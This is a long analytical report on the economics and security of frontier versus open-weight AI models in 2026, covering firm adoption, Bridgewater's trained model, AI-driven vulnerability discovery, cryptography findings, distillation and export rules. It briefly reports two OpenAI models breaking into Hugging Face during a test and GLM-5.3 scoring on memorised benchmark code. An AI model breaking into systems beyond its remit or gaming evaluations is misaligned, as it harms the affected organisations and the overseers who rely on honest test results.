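Firms' ability to reorganise around AI also affects who keeps the gains. If only one of the ten accounting firms could do so, the price of a tax return would stay near $100 and that firm would keep earning an extra $30 on each one. Gains reach customers sooner when many firms can adopt AI to the same extent.

*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reported an Atlanta Fed survey that asked executives about all their firms' spending on AI, including software, hardware, training and support staff. Firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in 2026, 50% more than in 2025. But more than half expected to spend $200 or less per employee, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. A handful of firms gave answers so far above the rest that Barrero and colleagues capped the highest 1%. Without the cap, the average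 would have been 50% higher.

The survey implies total spending on AI of about $280 billion by private American firms. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $108 billion a year worldwide by the autumn, so most of the $280 billion must go to other suppliers and the firms' own staff. This fits the idea that adopting AI costs more than buying access to a model.

Expected gains are just as uneven. In the four-country survey, executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, but 60% expected no effect at their own firm. The other 40% must have expected about 3.5% on average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more parts of the business performed better commercially, though successful firms can afford to experiment more.

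Basic use, by contrast, has spread widely and costs little. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and 86% used AI. Of those users, 63% used it every day and 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Only 18% had fully integrated AI into their main operations, according to an earlier Tribune report, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who join a Goldman training programme are probably keener than most to use AI.

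Large firms are also moving ahead in using agents. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion of revenue said they were using agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. If this continues, the large adopters may keep their savings for several years before competitors force them to cut prices.

### Bridgewater's own model

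Lasting gains are more likely when an adopter adds something that competitors can't buy. The hedge fund Bridgewater tried this with its investors' judgment, with help from Thinking Machines Lab, a company that sells tools for training models. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six routine tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investment professional or finding where the boilerplate starts in an email. The investors found these tasks trivial but struggled to explain how they did them. For example, they judged that an article on Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant to American markets but that one on his threat of new tariffs on China was relevant.

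Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with the investors about half the time when the instructions only named the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reworded some of the questions. Asking for three labels instead of two helped, because a small company's share sale can be relevant to finance and still uninteresting to a fund that bets on whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s in percentage terms, but the investors wanted at least 80%.

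Bridgewater next trained an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. It first bought labelled examples from outside contractors, but many of the labels were wrong, and checking all of them would have taken too much of its experts' time. So it trained a model on the flawed labels and tested that model on the same examples. Where the model's answer still differed from the label, either the label was wrong or the case was hard, and the experts checked only those cases. Bridgewater then trained Qwen on the corrected set with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the labels, and tested it on examples it hadn't seen.

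| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Best frontier model, with the experts' instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B after the full training method | 84.7% |

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies the frontier model in the table as GPT-5.5. Bridgewater's model made 30% fewer mistakes and cost 13.8 times less to run. The frontier premium on these tasks was negative, so GPT-5.5 would not have been the better buy at any price above the open model's.

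The expert labels weren't enough by themselves. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a fuller version of the study, reports that accuracy fell to 72%, below GPT-5.5's, when the team mixed all six tasks in each batch of training examples instead of alternating between them. A firm with good labels but no skill in training models could have ended up with a cheaper but less accurate model.

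The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that all the numbers come from the companies' own evaluation, and Thinking Machines sells the training tool they used. The study also compares a model trained on the investors' labels with frontier models that had only instructions. It measures accuracy as agreement with Bridgewater's investors, so it doesn't show that better filtering led to better investments.

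Lower running costs may be a minor part of the benefit. If a frontier model cost 10 cents per document, a firm with a million documents a year would cut its bill from $100,000 to about $7,200. At $300 an hour, the saving would pay for only about 310 hours of expert work. The extra accuracy matters more, especially if it saves the investors from reading documents themselves.

Competitors can download the same Qwen model and rent the same training tool, but they would need their own experts to produce equally good labels. If a new frontier model overtakes Bridgewater's, the fund can reuse its labels to train a stronger open model. It would have to pay for the training again and update the labels as its investors changed their minds about what matters.

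## Why security value depends on who else has the capability

Bridgewater's trained model saves its investors the same reading time no matter how many other funds build one like it. But any edge it gives them in the markets would shrink as other funds caught up, because they would all be trading on the same news. The saved time has absolute value, which doesn't depend on who else has the capability, while the trading edge has relative value, which comes from doing something a rival can't yet do or defend against. Most office work has absolute value, but much of the value in computer security and espionage is relative, so a model that is good enough for office work can fail there.

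Suppose a company's software contains 100 serious flaws. Its security team uses a model that finds 80 of them, and the team fixes all 80. Attackers with the same model then find nothing, because it misses the remaining 20. Attackers with a newer model that finds 90, including the same 80, find ten unfixed flaws, and one may be enough to break in. The team's model performs the same in both cases. The buyer's rule doesn't include what anyone else is using, so it can't settle the team's choice of model.

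### The value of a head start

A defender who gets a new model before attackers do can use the time to fix the flaws the model finds. If the defender fixes 20% of the remaining flaws each month, the share still open after t months is 0.8ᵗ. A three-month lead leaves 51% of the flaws open when the attackers catch up, and a six-month lead leaves 26%. The table shows the share left open at three repair rates.

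| Lead | 10% fixed per month | 20% fixed per month | 30% fixed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 months | 73% | 51% | 34% |
| 6 months | 53% | 26% | 12% |
| 12 months | 28% | 7% | 1% |

Doubling the speed of fixing helps about as much as doubling the lead. A defender who fixes 10% of the remaining vulnerabilities each month and has a three-month lead still has 73% of them open when the lead ends. Extending the lead to six months would reduce that to 53%, while fixing 20% a month with the original lead would reduce it to 51%.

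These shares understate the risk to any single organisation, because an attacker doesn't need all the flaws. If an organisation's systems had ten serious flaws, each with an independent 26% chance of still being open, the chance that all ten were closed would be less than 5%. A year's lead would raise that chance to only about 49%.

The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws. If they added five a month for every 100 present at the start, a six-month lead would leave 45 open instead of 26, and no lead would be long enough to bring the number below 25. The model also assumes that flaws are fixed at a steady pace, although the easy repairs probably come first, and that attackers can't find any flaws until they catch up, when in practice they improve gradually and can already find some.

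Attackers can use a published security fix to find the flaw it repairs while most users are still exposed. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It believed that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical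 severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Much less of that work had reached users.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
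| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that maintainers agreed to take unchecked. If the checked sample is typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of those. If they fixed 2% of the remaining flaws each month, 89% would still be unfixed after a six-month lead. That is probably too pessimistic, since maintainers were early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought it had missed some fixes. But several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

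Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. A model below the frontier seems to have been good enough for repair when the code's owner had staff to do the work. Anthropic later promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to steadily shift support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* similarly concluded that Mythos and other frontier models had sped up discovery without speeding up repair.

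The partners' results don't show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models, because the partners were also searching harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. On Epoch's index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

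The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch thought older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The test on curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, supports this view. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview added one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered.

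### Whether cheap models find the same flaws

If small open models could do what Mythos Preview did, defenders on the list never had much of a lead. Stanislav Fort tested this for *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. He isolated the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them open. All eight found the flaw. When he tested them on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only one recovered the full explanation, and another classified the code as safe.

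Fort acknowledged that he had told the models where to look. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another security company, Semgrep, measured how much that matters. Semgrep gave five models two of the showcase flaws, with eight attempts each, first in the whole file and then in the relevant function alone. None of the models, including the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, identified either flaw completely in a whole file. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus got the main finding and mechanism right in none of its eight attempts with the whole file and in all eight with the function alone. GPT-5.4 went from two to eight, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts among its open contenders, went from none to six.

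The cheap models also struggled to tell when code was safe. When a reader pointed this out, Fort ran six of them three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code. One correctly identified it as safe every time, while three reported a flaw every time. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a model that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would produce ten real findings and 999 false alarms. If each took an hour to check, a team would spend about 1,000 hours to find ten flaws. In Anthropic's scan, about 91% of the serious findings that people checked were real.

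Attackers and defenders can, however, automate the narrowing down. Semgrep found that models were much more effective when ordinary software first picked out suspicious parts of the code, and Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. Cheap models also allow many more attempts. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus run buys about 71 DeepSeek runs. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 71 attempts would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Semgrep's attempts don't look independent, though, because a model that missed a flaw once often missed it all eight times.

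Each company sells the kind of system its study found valuable, but their results are consistent. Cheap models can recognise many known flaws in a short piece of code. They are much worse at searching a large program unaided, and neither study tested whether cheap models could build the kind of exploits that made Mythos Preview stand out.

### How long the lead lasts

The lag in cyber skills is the better guide to how long defenders have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar skills without safeguards. AISI's tests used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The main network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI and Epoch have since made their own estimates, and Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in the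 autumn.

| Test | Open model (2026) | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August) | leading closed models | 6–7 months |
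| Anthropic, exploit building | GLM-5.3 (August) | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were catching up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will repeat those jumps.

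The two results for GLM-5.3 imply different lags behind closed models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. If Epoch counted its 6 to 7 months from GLM-5.3's release, the open model was only at the level that closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic used one benchmark and Epoch several, so I trust Epoch's figure more as a measure of general hacking skill. For a defender worried about one kind of attack, the shorter lag in Anthropic's test may still be the relevant one.

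Other GLM-5.3 scores also need careful interpretation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's figures put the model ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test that uses known software flaws. In June, Epoch suspected that the leading models were already close to the maximum score on CyberGym, which would make it useless for ranking them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found memorized code had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined in one set of tests. Memorized code won't help find flaws in a company's private software. In Irregular's simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model.

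Defenders in Project Glasswing had a lead of four to five months before GLM-5.3's weights became freely available. If they fixed 20% of their remaining flaws each month, roughly 35% to 40% of the original flaws would still have been open by then. Z.ai gave selected security partners the model about two weeks before it published the weights. At the same pace, that would be enough time to fix only about a tenth of their flaws.

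### The cryptography findings

The makers of a program can fix a flaw for the people who run it, but a weakness in the mathematics of a widely used cryptographic algorithm threatens everyone who relies on it until they replace it. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to resist future quantum computers as well.

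The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries a "significant threat" earlier that week, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Both assessments could be right, since a method that almost nobody has can become dangerous once others find it.

The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview helped its researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so publication advanced research without exposing users to attack.

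While the December methods stay secret, everyone who relies on the older codes has more time to replace them. The two companies know the most and plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The US government may also gain, because a government that knows of a weakness before its rivals could use it to read their messages until they found it too or changed their codes. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this. It has urged a faster change of codes, which would remove the advantage wherever people followed the advice.

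The secret is also less complete than it looks, because a rival who knows that a search will succeed has good reason to spend heavily on it. The companies' assurance about the post-quantum standards also narrows the search to older methods. Two laboratories made such discoveries separately, which suggests that the discoveries follow from a certain level of capability, so a third laboratory with a similar model may well make them too. In the debate over slowing legitimate research, the companies argued that doing so would not stop adversaries from pursuing theirs, but every additional researcher who learns a method could leak it. The NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

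If open models trail in this kind of mathematics by six or seven months, as they do in hacking, some might be able to find the weaknesses around the middle of 2027. That is only a rough guess, because the models that found them were unreleased and the companies won't say when they made the discoveries. Hospitals, banks and governments that took longer than OpenAI and Anthropic to change their codes would then be exposed. Changing codes also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, so a head start doesn't help with those.

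### Intelligence and military use

The newest model can matter a great deal in direct contests, such as breaking codes and finding flaws in an opponent's systems. Much intelligence work is closer to what Bridgewater did. An agency with a million intercepted messages needs to know which few an analyst should read. Its rivals don't have the messages or its analysts' judgments about them, and an older model trained on both may well do better than the best commercial one, as Bridgewater's did.

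Governments that handle secret material have another reason to prefer open-weight models, which they can run privately without sending any data to the developer. A closed model can offer nearly the same privacy if its developer installs it on the government's own computers, but the government then depends on the developer for each new version.

A less accurate model can be more useful if its supply is more dependable. Suppose a frontier model identifies military vehicles correctly in 95% of satellite images, and an older model that is always available does so in 90%. If the frontier model is unavailable one day in ten, it correctly identifies the vehicles in only 85.5% of images, and the older model is the better choice. The two are equal when the frontier model is unavailable for about 19 days a year, roughly as long as a US government order kept Anthropic's two best models off the market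 in June 2026. An outage would do more harm during a crisis, when the images matter most.

How well a model is integrated into military operations can matter more than how capable it is or who else has it. A drone that has lost its radio link can use only a model that fits on board, and a correct warning is of little use to a commander who gets it an hour late. Militaries therefore have reason to spend on communications, training and smaller models before paying for the newest model.

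Open-weight models have a disadvantage in military use that they don't have in office work. An enemy who knows which model an army uses can download it and test decoys until one fools it. Further training on secret data makes this harder because the enemy no longer has the exact model, but decoys that fool the original may still fool the trained version.

### Defenders who aren't on the list

Some critics of restricted access think it protects the wrong people. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American models for cyber defence, and that no one drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next. It argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for defence in the near term for most states and companies.

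In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was weaker than the attacking models, probably because the value of much of the work after a break-in, such as going through records of what happened, doesn't depend on which models others have. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can.

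Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) argued in June that open models had made restrictions on Mythos pointless. The tests from that month don't support this, because the best open model only matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Uren's case was stronger by October, after Anthropic's own test of GLM-5.3.

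Whether a hospital gains from the release of a strong open model depends on what its attackers would have had otherwise. Suppose the hospital and its attackers get the model on the same day, and the hospital fixes 20% of its remaining flaws each month. Over the first six months, an average of about 61% of the flaws are open at the start of each month. Without the release, the flaws would stay hidden and do no harm if the attackers got nothing similar. If the attackers stole the model or built their own while the hospital had nothing, all of the flaws would be open to them.

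In this example, release makes the hospital safer over those six months only if the attackers had more than a 61% chance of getting such a model anyway. For a hospital with few technical staff that fixed 5% a month, the chance would have to be above 88%. The case for release is stronger over a longer period, because the hospital keeps fixing flaws, and when hospitals get early access. The chance is probably high enough for intelligence services, which can build or steal strong models. It may often be too low for ordinary criminals, who are usually more likely to attack a hospital.

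## Whether strong open models will keep coming

Hospitals, hosting companies and firms like Bridgewater can benefit from an open model without paying for its training. The developer pays for it and then gives up most of its chance to charge for the model. Strong open models will keep coming only while some developers gain enough in other ways to justify the expense.

### Why companies give models away

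A free model can help its maker sell something else. Amazon published Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Customers can download it or rent it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a preview version on those chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 on the standard service. A company that downloads Ergo gets the same weights as Amazon's cloud customers, but probably not the same speed.

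The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. It offers the model to organisations that want to run AI on their own premises, and also sells computing and services. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the licence as free until the user sells hosting of the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also restricts large hosts. Terms like these help a developer recover its training costs, but they weaken the competition between hosts that pushes prices down.

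Meta's releases make less commercial sense by themselves. In October it launched Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later it gave away Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, doubts that Meta can easily sell Muse Wonder, because Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force and its free model will be good enough for many of the buyers it needs.

Giving the model away makes more sense if Meta gains when its rivals earn less. If open models forced Anthropic to cut prices by 10% and its customers used no more tokens, Anthropic would lose nearly $7 billion in revenue a year at its third-quarter pace. Meta, which relies on advertising, would lose very little. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a different reason in an August essay, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that America needed open models to challenge DeepSeek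 and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, think Chinese developers also want to undermine the revenue of the American laboratories. Both commercial motives are inferred from the companies' interests, since nobody has published internal documents that would settle the question.

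A developer may also open a model because the companies that build on it help improve the next one. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) models this with data from Hugging Face. Each developer chooses how open to be, and other companies then choose which model to build on. The developer learns from what those companies do, which improves its next model and attracts more of them. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. If opening a model cost $100 million in lost sales, for example, the developer would get back less than $50 million at once and would have to make up the rest with later models.

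The estimate doesn't show that developers get the rest back. Jamison and Yu assume that developers choose sensibly, so any motive not counted in the short-run benefits, including prestige and government support, is counted as long-run value. It is also unclear how much developers learn from people who download their models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But a company that adapts a downloaded model can usually keep its data to itself.

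Open releases have attracted users. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face by March. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

Governments have their own reasons to want open models. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai and presented China as a provider of international public goods in AI (Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*). *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this to Huawei's spread of Chinese telecom equipment, with free weights creating demand for the Chinese products around them. State backing could keep releases coming when sales don't cover the cost, but it also gives one government more influence over whether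 they continue.

### Methods and costs

Other developers can copy much of how leading models work from published papers. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through a few parts of the model, which takes far less computing. DeepSeek published a detailed report on it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that several of the techniques DeepSeek used originally came from American researchers. Muse Spark Open now uses about 5.1% of its parameters for each token, and Mistral Large 4 about 4.9%.

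Good methods let a developer do more with fewer chips. Mistral says it trained Large 4, a very large model, from scratch on a modest cluster of 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centres, according to Cornelißen. Mistral also called it the best open-weight model for coding, but in Amazon (2026) it solved 59% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a coding test, while GLM-5.3, an open model published earlier, solved 70%.

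Staying close to the frontier gets more expensive over time, even though reaching any given level of capability gets cheaper. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites an estimate that the training cost of leading models had been growing about 2.4 times a year. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train today. At that growth rate, a leading model cost about $645 million six months ago. If cheaper methods have since halved the cost of matching that older model, a follower six months behind pays about $323 million. If these trends continue, then a year from now the follower will need about $775 million to stay six months behind. It still pays less than the leader, but its costs grow at the same rate.

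Rising cost is the main reason to doubt that developers will keep giving away their strongest models. A developer with good reason to give away a model that cost $300 million may not have enough reason to give away one that cost $2 billion.

### What distillation contributes

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, further lowers costs for developers trailing the leaders. It helps most with tasks that the weaker model rarely gets right. A model that solves a hard programming task once in 500 attempts needs about five million attempts to produce 10,000 correct solutions, while a stronger model that succeeds half the time needs about 20,000.

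Distillation helps less as the weaker model improves, and the follower can't start until it has access to the stronger one. Distillation can therefore shorten a lag, but a company that relied on it alone would have trouble taking the lead.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. But the amount of text is a poor measure of its effect, because developers typically use such examples late in training, when a relatively small number of good ones can greatly change a model's abilities.

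In July the White House alleged that Moonshot had used answers from Claude Fable 5 to help train Kimi K3, according to *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times. Fable had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, because Anthropic released it on 9 June and had to withdraw it from 12 June to 1 July. In that time, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but could hardly have used them as the basis for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Older Claude models had been available for much longer and could have contributed more.

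Estimates of distillation's importance differ partly because outsiders see only one side of the process. Anthropic can count suspicious requests but can't see how the answers were used, while Moonshot knows how it trained its model but hasn't said. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, which nobody outside these companies can do. The makers of closed models also benefit politically if people believe the effect is large, while their Chinese competitors benefit if people believe it is small. Kotasthane and colleagues credit both distillation and efficient design for China's lower training costs.

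People also disagree about what to count. Collecting answers through fake accounts breaks a provider's rules, but using an open model as the teacher may be entirely legitimate. Sequoia Capital says Western laboratories are using Chinese models as teachers, and that Thinking Machines' Inkling, for example, was trained partly on such data. Zuckerberg has asked for fewer American restrictions on data and distillation, defending the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*). His request suggests that Meta considers distillation very valuable.

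### Developers who stop publishing their best work

Meta has already withheld the weights of its best models once. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In August Meta promised to publish a later version, and it released the weights in October, after Muse Wonder had become its top model. If other developers also sold each model for six months before publishing its weights, a model three months behind the frontier at launch would be about nine months behind when people could download it.

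By April, some Chinese developers had started to keep the weights of their newest models private. The newsletter ChinaTalk concluded that they couldn't afford to train expensive models and then give them away, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. The article also cites research by Habibi, who found that the incentive to publish a model may weaken as it approaches the frontier.

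Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have been predicting a Chinese turn to closed models since DeepSeek R1, but the open releases have kept coming. Three days after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max.

The leading American laboratories mostly don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of theirs, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Anthropic can block an account that collects too many answers from Claude, but it couldn't block anyone who ran Claude on their own computers. The institute proposes giving the laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate against distillation, if they publish capable open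 models that have passed independent safety tests on a regular schedule.

### Rules on exports and chips

China could restrict new releases by law. In early July its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included a ban on publishing them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, summarises Reuters' account of the meeting.

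The draft export controls that followed on 16 October were milder. They list 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

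The exemptions protect models already released. A developer might still need permission to publish a new one, which the ministry could delay or refuse. The draft also leaves companies free to sell foreigners access to a closed model, which gives them another reason to stop publishing weights. But Beijing's foreign policy is a reason to keep allowing open releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes repeated official promises to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities, and one Chinese academic's case for offering them open models as a "digital public good". A government with those aims may hold back only the strongest models.

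The American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Renting such chips abroad had let Chinese developers use Nvidia's products without importing them. The rule doesn't cover smaller amounts of computing power, and it doesn't stop anyone from downloading or hosting a Chinese model.

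Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each model were just as close to the frontier on its release day. A developer whose models are three months behind at release is six months behind on average if it releases every six months, and nine months behind if it releases once a year. Other developers' releases usually fill some of the gaps, but the rule affects all Chinese developers at once.

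### Action against distillation and open weights

Makers of closed models are trying to stop others from training on their models' answers, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information about it since April through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to remio. After the allegation about K3, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could impose sanctions or add companies to the "entity list", which restricts what American firms may sell to them.

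Blocking accounts would reduce the number of new answers the companies collect, but they would keep the ones they already have. Sanctions could make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips or do business abroad, but they would not remove existing copies of K3. Developers would still use strong open models to train new ones, because neither measure affects that practice.

Other proposals would restrict the open models themselves. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, reported that officials were considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models but couldn't agree on what to do. The security argument for such limits is that Chinese models have weak safeguards. CNAS (2026) cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused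 nearly all of them. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restrictions would harm innovation and liberty more than the models harm security.

Limits like these would not affect American open models, and they would be easiest to enforce against the cloud companies that host Chinese ones. Private use would be much harder to police. Uren notes that a November congressional report warned that sales data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because companies can run them on their own machines. The report recommended controlling chips, acting against distillation, and building up an American supply of open models. Uren thinks the last of these is its best idea.

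American open models are still weaker than Chinese ones. In early December Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind the frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the lag between open models and the frontier would nearly double at once. It might then grow further, because some Western developers use Chinese models to train their own. A complete halt in both countries is much less likely, since Amazon, Meta and Mistral have different reasons to publish and answer to different governments.

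### What a downloaded copy is worth later

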